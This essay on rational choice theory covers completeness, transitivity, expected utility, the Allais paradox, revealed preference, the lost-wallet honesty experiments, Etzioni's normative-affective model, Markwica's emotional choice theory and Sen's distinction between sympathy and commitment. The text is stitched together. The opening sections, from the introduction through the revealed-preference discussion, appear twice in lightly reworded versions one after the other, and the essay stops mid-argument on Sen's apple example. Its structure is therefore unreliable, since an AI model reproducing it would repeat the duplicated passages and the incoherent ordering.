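# Emotion and Moral Commitment in Human Choice, and the Rational-Choice Models They Challenge

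## What rational-choice models assume

Rational choice theory is a family of models that explain behaviour by assuming that a person ranks her available options and chooses the one she ranks highest. These models are central to economics and common in philosophy and the social sciences. Critics such as the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the economists Amartya Sen and Robert Frank have argued that emotions and moral commitments also shape what people notice, refuse and choose. Defenders reply that a ranking can reflect anything a person cares about, including morality. Much of the disagreement is about what the theory claims, because economists and philosophers have used the name for claims of very different strength.

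### From a ranking to numbers

A preference is a comparison between options. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok for her holiday finds Cardiff more desirable, and someone who finds them equally desirable is indifferent between them. Such comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) offers these conditions as a preliminary account of rational preference, though philosophers dispute both.

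Completeness means that, for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. This is easy to accept for two investment portfolios, but much less plausible for a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think she can rationally have no ranking in such a case, as long as she could add one without contradicting the rankings she already has.

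Transitivity means that if a person ranks Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, then she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a woman holds a ticket to Amsterdam, but prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. She trades her ticket for one to Bangkok, trades that for one to Cardiff, and then gives up the Cardiff ticket and a dollar to get the Amsterdam ticket back. Each trade suited her preferences, but she now has the ticket she started with and one dollar less, and a dealer could repeat the same trades with her.

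The philosopher Larry Temkin, among others, doubts that this settles the matter. A car buyer might prefer the first car to the second for its speed, the second to the third for its safety, and the third to the first for its beauty, so that she has a reason for each preference in the cycle. The philosopher John Broome would answer that if a comparison changes how she sees a car, the description of the car should include that change, which removes the cycle. Defenders of rational choice often redescribe options in this way, but the more freely they may do so, the less any pattern of choice can count against the theory.

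If the woman instead has an orderly ranking, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, we can number them 3, 2 and 1. These numbers form a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would work just as well, since only their order matters. For any finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. So at this stage, "she maximises utility" means only that she chooses by a ranking without gaps or cycles. It implies nothing about whether she seeks pleasure or is selfish.

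### Expected utility and its axioms

Numbers that record only the order in which someone ranks prizes can't be averaged to compare gambles reliably. One gamble might offer even chances of prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another even chances of prizes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5, so the first looks better. But the 5 only marks the top prize, and replacing it with 10 would leave the order unchanged while raising the second gamble's average to 5, so the second would look better.

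To remedy this, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring how much a person wants something by the risk she will take to get it. Say Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1. The woman chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens when Cardiff has a three-in-four chance, Bangkok scores 0.75, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The end points are arbitrary (with 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok scores 4), but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores are now meaningful. The scores still can't be compared between people. Two people can have the same scores even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option.

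The calculation generalises. If a lottery L gives outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

and a person who maximises expected utility takes the option with the highest total. Where nobody supplies the probabilities, as when a mountaineer has to judge the weather, Leonard Savage's version of 1954 puts her own degrees of confidence in their place.

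Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified this formula with a theorem. If a person's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Conversely, anyone who chooses that way satisfies the axioms.

One assumption is continuity. If a person ranks death below her present state, and her present state below gaining $10, then some gamble between death and $10 must be exactly as good to her as her present state. Many people who object that no chance of death is small enough would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, though a car might kill them on the way. For illustration, if death is valued at minus one million, the present state at 0 and gaining $10 at 1, the break-even risk of death is about one in a million. The axiom requires only that some break-even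 risk above zero exists, and the size can vary from person to person. It rules out valuing anything so highly that one would refuse to expose it to even the tiniest risk for an ordinary gain.

The other axiom is independence, which means that a person's ranking of two lotteries should not depend on what the lotteries have in common. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous challenge to this axiom in 1953. In the version below, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

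| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 and L3 over L4. But within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, and without that column the two choices are identical. In terms of utility, choosing L2 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) exceeds 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). Choosing L3 means the reverse, so no assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts fits both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects chose this way in a problem of the same form. The reasoning behind this pattern is understandable. Someone who draws ticket 1 under L1 gets nothing after passing up a certain $2,400, whereas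 neither L3 nor L4 guarantees a prize.

### From "she chose it" to "she prefers it"

Because preferences can't be observed directly, some economists infer what a person prefers from what she chooses, and call the result a revealed preference. Their test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who takes x when she could have had y must not take y on another occasion when she could have had x.

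On the strictest reading, preference is choice, or the disposition to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, since the agent has to choose something. But I think most readers will find that this makes completeness too easy to satisfy, because a woman who agonises between two job offers and finally accepts one at random counts as having ranked them.

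## What rational-choice models assume

Rational choice theory is a family of models that explain behaviour by supposing that a person ranks her options and takes the one she ranks highest. These models are central to economics and common in philosophy and the social sciences. Critics such as the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the economists Amartya Sen and Robert Frank have argued that emotions and moral commitments also shape what people notice, refuse and choose. Defenders reply that a ranking can reflect anything a person cares about, including morality. Much of the disagreement is about what the theory claims, because economists and philosophers have used the same name for claims of very different strength.

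### From a ranking to numbers

A preference is a comparison of how desirable two options are. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok for her holiday finds Cardiff more desirable, and someone who finds them equally desirable is indifferent between them. Two conditions turn a set of such comparisons into a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents them as a preliminary account of rational preference, and philosophers dispute both.

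Completeness means that, for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. This is plausible for two investment portfolios, but much less so for a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think it can be rational to have no ranking in the second case, provided she could add one without violating the other conditions.

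Transitivity means that if someone ranks Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, then she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam. A common argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a woman prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and holds a ticket to Amsterdam. She trades it for a ticket to Bangkok, trades that for one to Cardiff, and then gives up the Cardiff ticket plus a dollar to get the Amsterdam ticket back. Each trade fit her preferences, but she now has her original ticket and one dollar less, and a dealer could repeat the trades with her.

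The philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned whether transitivity must always hold. A car buyer might have reasons to prefer the first car to the second for its speed, the second to the third for its safety, and the third to the first for its beauty, which makes her preferences a cycle. The philosopher John Broome would answer that if the comparison changes how she sees a car, the description of the car should include that change, which removes the cycle. Defenders of rational choice often redescribe options in this way, but the more freely a theorist may do so, the less any pattern of choice can count as evidence against the theory.

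If the woman ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok next and Cardiff highest, we can assign them the numbers 1, 2 and 3. This assignment is a utility function, which gives higher numbers to preferred options. The numbers 1, 2 and 300 would work just as well, since only their order matters. For any finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. So at this stage, "she maximises utility" means only that she chooses by a ranking without gaps or cycles. It doesn't imply that she seeks pleasure or is selfish.

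### Expected utility and its axioms

Numbers that record only the order of a person's preferences cannot be averaged to compare gambles. If one gamble offers even chances of prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of prizes numbered 0 and 5, the first has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the gambles.

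Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to remedy this by measuring how much a person wants something by the risk she will take to get it. Suppose Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1. We offer the woman either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until she does not mind which she gets. If she is indifferent when Cardiff has a three-in-four chance, Bangkok scores 0.75, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The end points are arbitrary (with 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok scores 4), but the relative sizes of the gaps are now meaningful. The gaps still can't be compared between people. Two people can have exactly the same scores even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

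The calculation generalises. If a lottery L gives outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

and a person who maximises expected utility takes the option with the highest total. Where nobody supplies the probabilities, as when a mountaineer has to judge the weather, Leonard Savage's version of 1954 puts her own degrees of confidence in their place.

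Von Neumann and Morgenstern offered a theorem in support of this formula. If a person's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, then she chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Conversely, anyone who chooses this way satisfies all four axioms.

One of the two is continuity. If she ranks death below staying as she is, and staying as she is below gaining $10, then some gamble between death and $10 must be exactly as good to her as staying as she is. Even the many people who protest that no chance of death is small enough would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, though a car might kill them on the way. Suppose, for illustration, that she values death at minus one million, her present state at 0 and the $10 at 1. The gamble then equals her present state when the risk of death is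 about one in a million. Continuity leaves the size of the risk up to the person, but it rules out a value so absolute that she would not expose it to even the tiniest risk for an ordinary gain.

The other axiom, independence, is that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect how she ranks them. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to it in 1953. In the version below, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

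| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 and also L3 over L4. But L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35–100, as do L3 and L4, and without those tickets the two choices are identical. Choosing L2 over L1 implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) exceeds 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and choosing L3 over L4 implies the reverse, so no assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts fits both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects chose this way in a problem of the same form. The reasoning behind the pattern is understandable. Someone who draws ticket 1 under L1 gets nothing after turning down a certain $2,400,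 whereas neither L3 nor L4 guaranteed any money.

### From "she chose it" to "she prefers it"

Because preferences cannot be observed directly, some economists infer them from what a person chooses, rather than starting with preferences to explain her choices. They call these inferred preferences revealed preferences. One test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who chose x when she could have had y must not choose y on another occasion when she could have had x.

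On the strictest reading, a preference is a choice, or the disposition to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, since a person has to choose something. But it follows rather too easily, because a woman who agonises between two job offers and finally accepts one at random counts as having ranked them. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. To infer her preference from her choice, an observer then has to assume that she saw the options as he describes them, knew what she was getting, and chose by her ranking rather than from habit or by mistake.

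Sen's example of the last apple shows how inferring preferences from choices can fail. A guest who would like an apple leaves the last one on the table because she does not want to look greedy. If there had been two, she would have taken one. An observer who records only "apple" and "no apple" finds that she has violated the weak axiom, although her aims never changed. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, concludes that people can reverse a choice without changing their preferences. The guest's choices become consistent if the observer lists "taking the last apple" and "taking one of several" as different options, but he can only know to do so if he already has some idea of her motives, which he had hoped to do without.

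The inference has spread well beyond economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that machine-learning researchers make this inference when they fit a numerical reward function to human choices, usually allowing for random error.

### Narrow, wide and minimal versions

None of the axioms concerns what a person wants, so a miser and a saint can both satisfy them. Much of economics adds further assumptions, which Sen separated into three, as Osmani sets out: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and other features of her own life, her only goal is her own welfare, and her choices serve only her own goals.

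The narrow version of rational choice assumes that people consistently maximise their own welfare, and that their welfare does not depend on anyone else's. The wide version lets the welfare of others affect a person's own. In the account of Gary Becker, the economist who did most to develop this version, a father who suffers when his child goes hungry serves his own welfare by feeding her. The minimal version assumes only that people pursue some consistent goal, whatever it is. The axioms alone support only this minimal version. Defending the narrow or wide version requires evidence about what people want, which no representation theorem can supply.

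A finding can therefore contradict one version and leave another unaffected. For example, people weigh a modest loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size, which does not fit the smooth utility curve in the textbooks. Osmani accommodates this loss aversion by putting a kink in the curve at the person's present position, and the model can still assume that she is entirely selfish. After reviewing a series of such anomalies, Osmani concludes that many are compatible with even the narrowest version, that some contradict the narrow versions but not the broader ones, and that a few call for deeper changes. This assessment is generous to the models, since it lets the utility function change with the person's starting point or the menu in front of her. Still, it shows that an anomaly proves little until someone specifies which version it contradicts. Sen mainly disputes the third assumption.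 He holds that people sometimes act from commitment, a reason that breaks the link between a choice and the chooser's own welfare or goals.

### Describing choice and judging it

The claim that people maximise expected utility describes their behaviour, while the claim that they ought to do so sets a standard for it, and either can be true without the other. The descriptive claim has a modest form, in which people behave as if they attached utilities and probabilities to outcomes, and a bolder one, in which their desires and degrees of belief actually produce their choices in this way.

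The choices people make in Allais's lotteries are direct evidence against the descriptive claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory still has wide support as a norm, but few now accept it as an accurate description of how people choose. A norm can be correct even when people violate it, just as arithmetic is correct even when people make mistakes in addition. This defence is weaker when people understand that their choices conflict with the theory and still see nothing wrong with them, because the theorist then needs an argument for calling those choices mistakes.

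Sen objects to the norm for a different reason. He understands rationality as subjecting one's choices, aims and values to reasoned scrutiny. A person who has never examined her preferences falls short of this standard, even if they are perfectly consistent and satisfy every axiom.

### The lost wallet

A woman finds a wallet containing cash and the owner's address. Nobody saw her pick it up. She returns it, even though this means giving up the cash and an hour of her time.

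On the narrow version, she should have kept the wallet unless she hoped for a reward or feared being found out. If she had neither motive, her act is a counterexample to the narrow version as a description of how people choose, and a mistake if the version is read as advice. On the wide version, returning the wallet may have been in her interest, if the thought of the owner's distress would have hurt her more than losing the money and the hour. The minimal version fits her act easily, because she wanted to act honestly and did. But if she had kept the wallet, a theorist could have credited her with a goal that fitted that too.

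The amount of cash makes this example a sharper test. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant handed each wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office or similar place, claimed to have found it in the street, and left without giving any contact details. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards and a grocery list. Nearly all also held a key, and some held money. The team counted how many recipients emailed the owner within 100 days.

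If people are narrowly self-interested, they should return fewer lost wallets when the wallets contain more money. Cohn and colleagues note that standard models with altruism predict the same, because they assume people care less about strangers than about themselves. But recipients reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the team also tested wallets with $94.15, recipients reported 46 per cent of wallets without money, 61 per cent with $13.45 and 72 per cent with $94.15.

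These recipients were clerks at a counter, so they were slightly more observed than the woman in the story. But neither security cameras nor bystanders explained much of the difference, and people surveyed in the same three countries did not expect a bigger reward for returning more cash. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists one replication, in China in 2023, with a mixed outcome. Email replies came at a similar rate, but people had kept more of the wallets safe for their owner than the original figures suggested. Counting emails may therefore underestimate honesty, at least in some places.

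Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the owner and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. Recipients were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is useful only to the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more cash it held, while a key made no reliable difference to that feeling. A defender of the wide version can count the discomfort of feeling like a thief as a loss of welfare for the finder. Sen's objection depends on whether a person returns the wallet to escape that discomfort or because she thinks stealing is wrong, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

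The minimal version can easily accommodate the result after the fact by adding a dislike of theft that grows with the sum. But when the team asked 279 leading academic economists to forecast the American return rates, only 29 per cent predicted that returns would rise with the money. Their average guesses were 69 per cent for the empty wallet, 69 for the one with $13.45 and 66 for the one with $94.15.

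## Etzioni's claim that values and emotions govern most choices

Most economists accept that values and emotions influence what people want. Amitai Etzioni argued that they also influence, and usually decide, how people pursue it. He proposed a new model of decision-making based on this claim in *Normative-affective factors* (Etzioni, 1988) and developed it in a book published the same year, *The Moral Dimension*. He calls the values and emotions that shape choice normative-affective factors, and contrasts them with logical-empirical considerations, such as evidence about what an option costs and how well it works. According to Reese-Schaefer, in *Amitai Etzioni*, the thesis of *The Moral Dimension* is that people choose means "largely on the basis of emotions and value judgments" and use logic and evidence only secondarily.

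Etzioni's thesis is radical because of its claim about means. A rational-choice theorist can concede that a person's goals come from anywhere, including her morals, and still hold that she looks for the most efficient way to reach them. If Etzioni is right, adding goals to her utility function will not describe how she chooses. His examples include people who still smoked twenty years after striking evidence of the dangers came out, people who pay stockbrokers for useless advice, and people who buy overpriced life insurance. These cases show that people often choose poor means, but they don't show that values or emotions are responsible, since nicotine is addictive and insurance policies are hard to compare. *How rational we?* (Etzioni, 1987) also cites considerable evidence that people act on impulse or out of habit, but a habit need not express any value.

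### How values and emotions enter a decision

Suppose a woman's father has had a bad fall and can no longer cope alone. She could leave him to manage, move him into a care home, pay a carer to visit, or have him live with her. In the standard model, she scores all four options and chooses the one with the highest score. In Etzioni's model, values and emotions affect which options she scores, how she scores them, and what she knows about them.

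She never considers leaving her father to manage, although she would lose nothing by it. In *Social Norms* (2000), Etzioni illustrates this kind of exclusion with a Jewish butcher in an Orthodox community. If the butcher tried to sell pork, he would lose his customers overnight, and an economist can count that loss as a cost. But the butcher would probably dismiss the idea without serious thought, if it occurred to him at all, because selling pork is incompatible with who he is. He has no wish to sell pork, so the threat of losing customers does not hold him back.

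The daughter is still considering the care home, but she judges it on more than its fees and staff. Moving her father there feels like abandoning him, and that feeling makes each drawback look worse. She would take frequent staff changes at the home as a sign that nobody there would care about him, but would see them as a nuisance at an agency.

Her feelings also affect what she finds out. She telephones several agencies and asks friends about their carers, but she visits only one care home, notices a bad smell, and looks at no others. There may be an excellent home two streets away, but she doesn't learn of it, so she never sees evidence that could change her low opinion of care homes.

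Once she has decided on a carer and found three agencies she trusts, she compares their hourly rates and picks the cheapest. None of her values are at stake in the choice among the three, so she feels free to calculate. Etzioni holds that her values determine which choices she feels free to make this way. Societies set similar limits. Reese-Schaefer mentions adoption and constitutional rights as areas that moral obligations can keep free of markets.

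An economist who observed only the daughter's choice between agencies would correctly conclude that she was maximising carefully in that choice. Etzioni therefore wanted to keep neoclassical economics, the mainstream theory built on individual maximisation, and place it inside a broader theory of society. He called this broader theory the "I & We" paradigm, because people see themselves both as individuals and as members of communities. The daughter's idea of what she owes her father, for example, comes largely from the people she grew up among.

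An economist could reply that the daughter is saving effort. Nobody has time to investigate every option, so it makes sense to exclude some by a rule of thumb. Etzioni agrees that values and emotions can be an effective way to choose when information is hard to get. But he sees no reason to assume that the rules a community hands down are efficient. That would require some process that eliminates bad rules, as competition is supposed to eliminate bad firms, and he finds such competition rare. Good schools do not drive out bad ones, and well-run nursing homes coexist with very bad ones nearby. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers that a rule is efficient because it has lasted, but it does not show whether the daughter follows hers out of love, duty or a wish to avoid a tiring search.

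### Pleasure and morality as separate utilities

Two years before the book, Etzioni (1986) argued in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception* that people pursue at least two sources of value, pleasure and morality, and that neither reduces to the other. He called both "utilities" in an older sense of the word, meaning something that makes an option worth having rather than a number assigned to it.

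Etzioni distinguishes moral utility from three other kinds: the pleasure people get from their own consumption, the pleasure they get from others' consumption, and a purely formal utility that stands for whatever they happen to want. These three correspond roughly to the narrow, wide and minimal versions of rational choice, so he intends moral utility to add something that none of them contains.

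Etzioni's main reason is that doing one's duty often hurts. The studies he cites include some on kidney donors and on people who volunteered to give bone marrow. He argues that people do feel something when they act on their moral commitments, which he calls affirmation, but that it is far more complex than satisfaction and often comes with pain. This is his answer to defenders of a single utility, who could say that donors enjoy having done the right thing. In his more everyday examples, people save for old age partly because they think it indecent to depend on their children or the government, and they pay taxes partly because they regard the government as legitimate.

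The obvious difficulty is explaining how anyone chooses when the two utilities conflict. The daughter may have a duty to let her father live with her, and doing so may also make her miserable. To decide, it seems, she must weigh the duty against the misery, which requires a common measure. That measure would then be the single utility that Etzioni set out to replace. In *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, Brennan (1989) makes the related point that it is hard to understand what choosing would mean if the chooser could not rank the alternatives in some way.

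Etzioni anticipated part of this. He thought critics would worry that theorists who admit a second utility will keep adding more, until the confusion forces them to look for a common denominator again. He considered the worry unfounded, and he also questioned whether a single utility is as simple as it looks. In *Social Norms* he points out that Gary Becker, who starts from a few basic axioms, needed 18 pages of extra assumptions and equations to explain addiction. A theory with two utilities and fewer special assumptions might be simpler overall. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of untidiness, but it does not explain how the daughter decides.

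A better answer is that a ranking does not require a common measure. Suppose, for illustration, that we score three of her options for morality and for comfort:

| Option | Morality | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Care home | 2 | 8 |
| Visiting carer | 5 | 5 |
| Father lives with her | 8 | 2 |

If she always puts morality first and uses comfort only to break ties, she ranks living together highest, the carer next and the care home last. She has never converted comfort into morality or the reverse, but she still meets Brennan's requirement because she can rank every option.

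With only three options, an economist can still represent her ranking by a utility function, but this isn't always possible if morality and comfort vary continuously. At each level of morality, the most comfortable option would need a higher number than the least comfortable one, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. These gaps could not overlap, because every option at a higher level of morality must have a higher number than every option at a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of morality. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent her ranking.

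This defense applies only to someone who would give up any amount of comfort for the slightest moral gain. Few people are like that, and Etzioni does not claim they are. He thinks people combine self-interest and morality in a "judicious mix". A single utility function can usually represent someone who trades the two off smoothly, so the objection largely succeeds mathematically. But it doesn't affect his psychological claim that the two motives come from different sources and respond to different influences. Assigning each option a single number can capture which one a person chose without showing that duty and comfort conflicted.

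Philosophers might also dispute Etzioni's distinction between happiness and morality. Aristotle's word for the best human life, *eudaimonia*, translates as both "happiness" and "flourishing", and he thought a good person takes pleasure in acting well. Someone who agrees with Aristotle could accept that doing one's duty is often painful and still doubt that happiness and morality are separate goals.

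### What would count against the account

Etzioni's account and a cost-benefit model differ most clearly on how people behave when nobody is watching. If a town moves its rubbish dump much farther away, Etzioni argues, people who regard the norm against littering as an external cost will start to leave rubbish by the roadside when they are unlikely to be caught. People who have made the norm their own will keep driving to the dump. If they do break the norm, people in the first group should feel only shame before others, resent the norm, and try to evade or change it. Those in the second group should feel guilty, blame themselves, and change their behaviour.

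A defender of rational choice can reproduce much of this by adding a moral cost. In the simplest version, a person leaves rubbish by the road if

s > p × F + m

where s is what she saves by not driving, p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine and m is how much littering would trouble her conscience. With a large enough m, she drives to the dump even when p is zero. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers therefore have to look at more than whether she litters. They could measure her commitment in advance with a survey and see whether it predicts her behaviour once they allow for the costs. They could try to change her mind by persuasion while leaving the costs alone. They could also record whether she even looked for places to leave her rubbish. The formula treats littering as an option she scores and rejects, while Etzioni would expect her not to have considered it.

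Voting is one of Etzioni's main examples. If going to the polls costs a woman $10 worth of time and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, her party's victory would have to be worth $100 million to her to justify the trip. A public-spirited voter might reach that figure by counting the benefits to everyone else. But her expected benefit would still be ten times as large if the chance were one in a million, so close elections should draw noticeably more voters. Reese-Schaefer reports that in the research Etzioni drew on, closeness made very little difference. Most people voted regardless of the result they expected, as long as they thought the differences between the parties were important. This counts against the idea that people vote to decide elections, whether for selfish or unselfish reasons. It doesn't show that they vote from duty, since some may enjoy voting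 or want to be seen doing it.

Etzioni would accept the external explanation if researchers proved that people who seem to follow a norm for its own sake are really after approval or prestige. But he objects to presuming this without evidence, and he argues that voting and work done for enjoyment correlate with independent measures of people's inner commitments. His account would be hard to defend if measured commitments predicted nothing once researchers allowed for costs, or if people regularly investigated the options that their values are supposed to exclude.

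The claim about *most* choices is much harder to test because there is no settled way to count choices. Habit and price probably account for the majority if every item on a shopping list counts as a choice, but values easily do if options that people never consider count too, because the daughter would then be making a choice every day she did not abandon her father. The account also doesn't specify how strong a value will be in a given case. It is consistent with the finding that people returned lost wallets more often when they held more money, but no one could have used it to predict the size of the increase. Etzioni acknowledged that his factors were hard to quantify and might need to become "more parsimonious and more operational" before they could be used alongside economic analysis.

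### Why sociologists passed the book by

In 2008 the journal *Socio-Economic Review* marked the twentieth anniversary of Etzioni's book with a symposium in which four scholars assessed it and Etzioni replied. One of them, the sociologist Jens Beckert, who had found the book captivating as a graduate student, asks in *The road not taken* (2008) why the "new economic sociology" did not build on it. That field grew rapidly in the 1990s by studying markets as social networks and institutions.

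He offers three guesses. The book mixes an account of how people act in the economy with advice on how to organise it, and professional sociologists try to keep the two separate. It also takes many of its arguments from dissenting economists, and sociologists were not very pleased that economists had made those arguments first. American sociologists may also have disliked the book's resemblance to the work of Talcott Parsons, who had treated shared norms as the foundation of society. Several leaders of the new field had taught or studied in his old department at Harvard and sometimes defined their approach in opposition to his. Even if these guesses are correct, they give no reason to think Etzioni was wrong about how people choose.

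Beckert believes the field lost something by ignoring Etzioni. Its members rarely discussed their theory of action, and one of the most influential, Mark Granovetter, called rational action "a good working hypothesis". They also paid little attention to how markets affect the rest of society. Etzioni had argued that competition depends on moral and social bonds that it does not create, so an economy run entirely on self-interest might destroy the bonds it needs to work.

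Beckert suspects that the I & We paradigm relies too heavily on social norms to explain exchange in modern economies, and he doubts that it helps much to distinguish preferences from "meta-preferences" (preferences about what to prefer). He thinks the book's most important contribution may be to show, from many angles, that selfish utility maximisation cannot explain economic decisions. That conclusion concerns the narrow version of rational choice, so a defender of the minimal version could accept it. Beckert also saw the insight reaching economists through behavioural economics, though in a form he considered impoverished. Etzioni (2011) later took up that field in *Behavioral Economics*.

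### Emotion as a logic of its own

Etzioni puts values and emotions into a single category, which makes it hard to tell which of them is driving a choice. The political scientist Robin Markwica separates them in *Emotional Choices* (2018), a book about how leaders respond when another state threatens them. He argues that social scientists have mostly relied on two models of action. In one, people compare consequences, as rational-choice theory assumes. In the other, they do what their norms and identities make appropriate. Markwica adds emotional choice theory to complement these models, and argues that emotion has its own logic. In his account, norms and identities influence people over the long term, while emotions immediately prompt them to change course.

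Fear after the fall can explain why the daughter acts this week, but her sense of duty cannot, because she has had it for years. Markwica defines an emotion as a short-lived response, partly biological and partly cultural, that combines a judgement of the situation with feelings, bodily changes and expression, and prepares a person to deal with that situation. Culture shapes emotion through norms about what people ought to feel and how they may show it. A daughter who believes she ought to feel guilty about care homes may well come to feel guilty.

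Markwica's theory is more specific than Etzioni's because it assigns different tendencies to different emotions. Fear draws attention to threats, while anger brings a sense of power and makes risky options more attractive. Hope can make people more persistent and creative, but also more inclined to notice only the evidence that suits them. Some of these tendencies are too loosely defined to test easily. Frightened people may fight, flee or freeze, and humiliated people may withdraw or resist, so almost any response would fit the theory. Markwica claims only that emotions make certain responses more likely, and experiments on particular emotions test that better than single historical cases do.

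To apply the theory to a leader, a researcher must infer the leader's emotions from letters, memoirs, interviews and eyewitness accounts. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo finds the approach useful but warns that such evidence is hard to obtain, especially since the researcher must also reconstruct what the leader's culture taught him to feel. Ignas Kalpokas, another political scientist, considers the difficulty of finding out what other people feel the theory's most significant drawback, because analysts cannot use the theory at all without that information.

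## Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) divided people's concern for others into sympathy and commitment, and argued that standard economic theory had little room for commitment. Etzioni drew a similar line nine years later when he proposed separate utilities for pleasure and morality. Sen's essay opens with Francis Edgeworth's 1881 claim that economics starts from the principle that self-interest alone moves every agent. Sen points out that Edgeworth himself did not think the principle very realistic, but it strongly influenced later economic models.

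### Caring about others in two ways

Sympathy means that other people's fortunes affect one's own welfare. Commitment means acting for a reason that doesn't depend on one's own welfare. Sen's example is torture. If a woman feels sick when she learns that a government tortures its prisoners, that is sympathy. If the news leaves her feeling no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Suppose she gives £50 to a campaign against torture. If she gives out of sympathy, the campaign's success would make her feel better, and that may be worth more to her than the £50. If she gives out of commitment, she may lose the £50 without feeling any better.

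Sympathy need not lead to action. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, distinguishes contemplative sympathy, which is only a feeling, from active sympathy, in which a person helps someone else and feels better as a result. A woman who is glad that a stranger found her neighbour's lost dog feels contemplative sympathy. If she looks for the dog herself, her sympathy is active, and the benefit she can expect from it depends on her chance of finding the dog. If the neighbour's relief would be worth 10 to her and she has a 30 per cent chance of success, sympathy adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the expected value of looking. An economist can include this amount in an expected-utility calculation, so the wide version of rational choice can account for sympathy with little difficulty.

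Sen calls action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because it may serve the helper's own utility. Peacock argues that the helper need not be aiming at her own welfare. She may help entirely for her neighbour's sake and feel better only as a side effect. The utility calculation gives the same answer either way, so it can't show whether she is acting for her neighbour's sake or her own.

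Sen's other example concerns two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this was unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the small one. B replies that A has no reason to complain, because A got the small apple. But if A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because B's enjoyment pleases him, he ought to be content now. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should, and would have minded giving up the large one.

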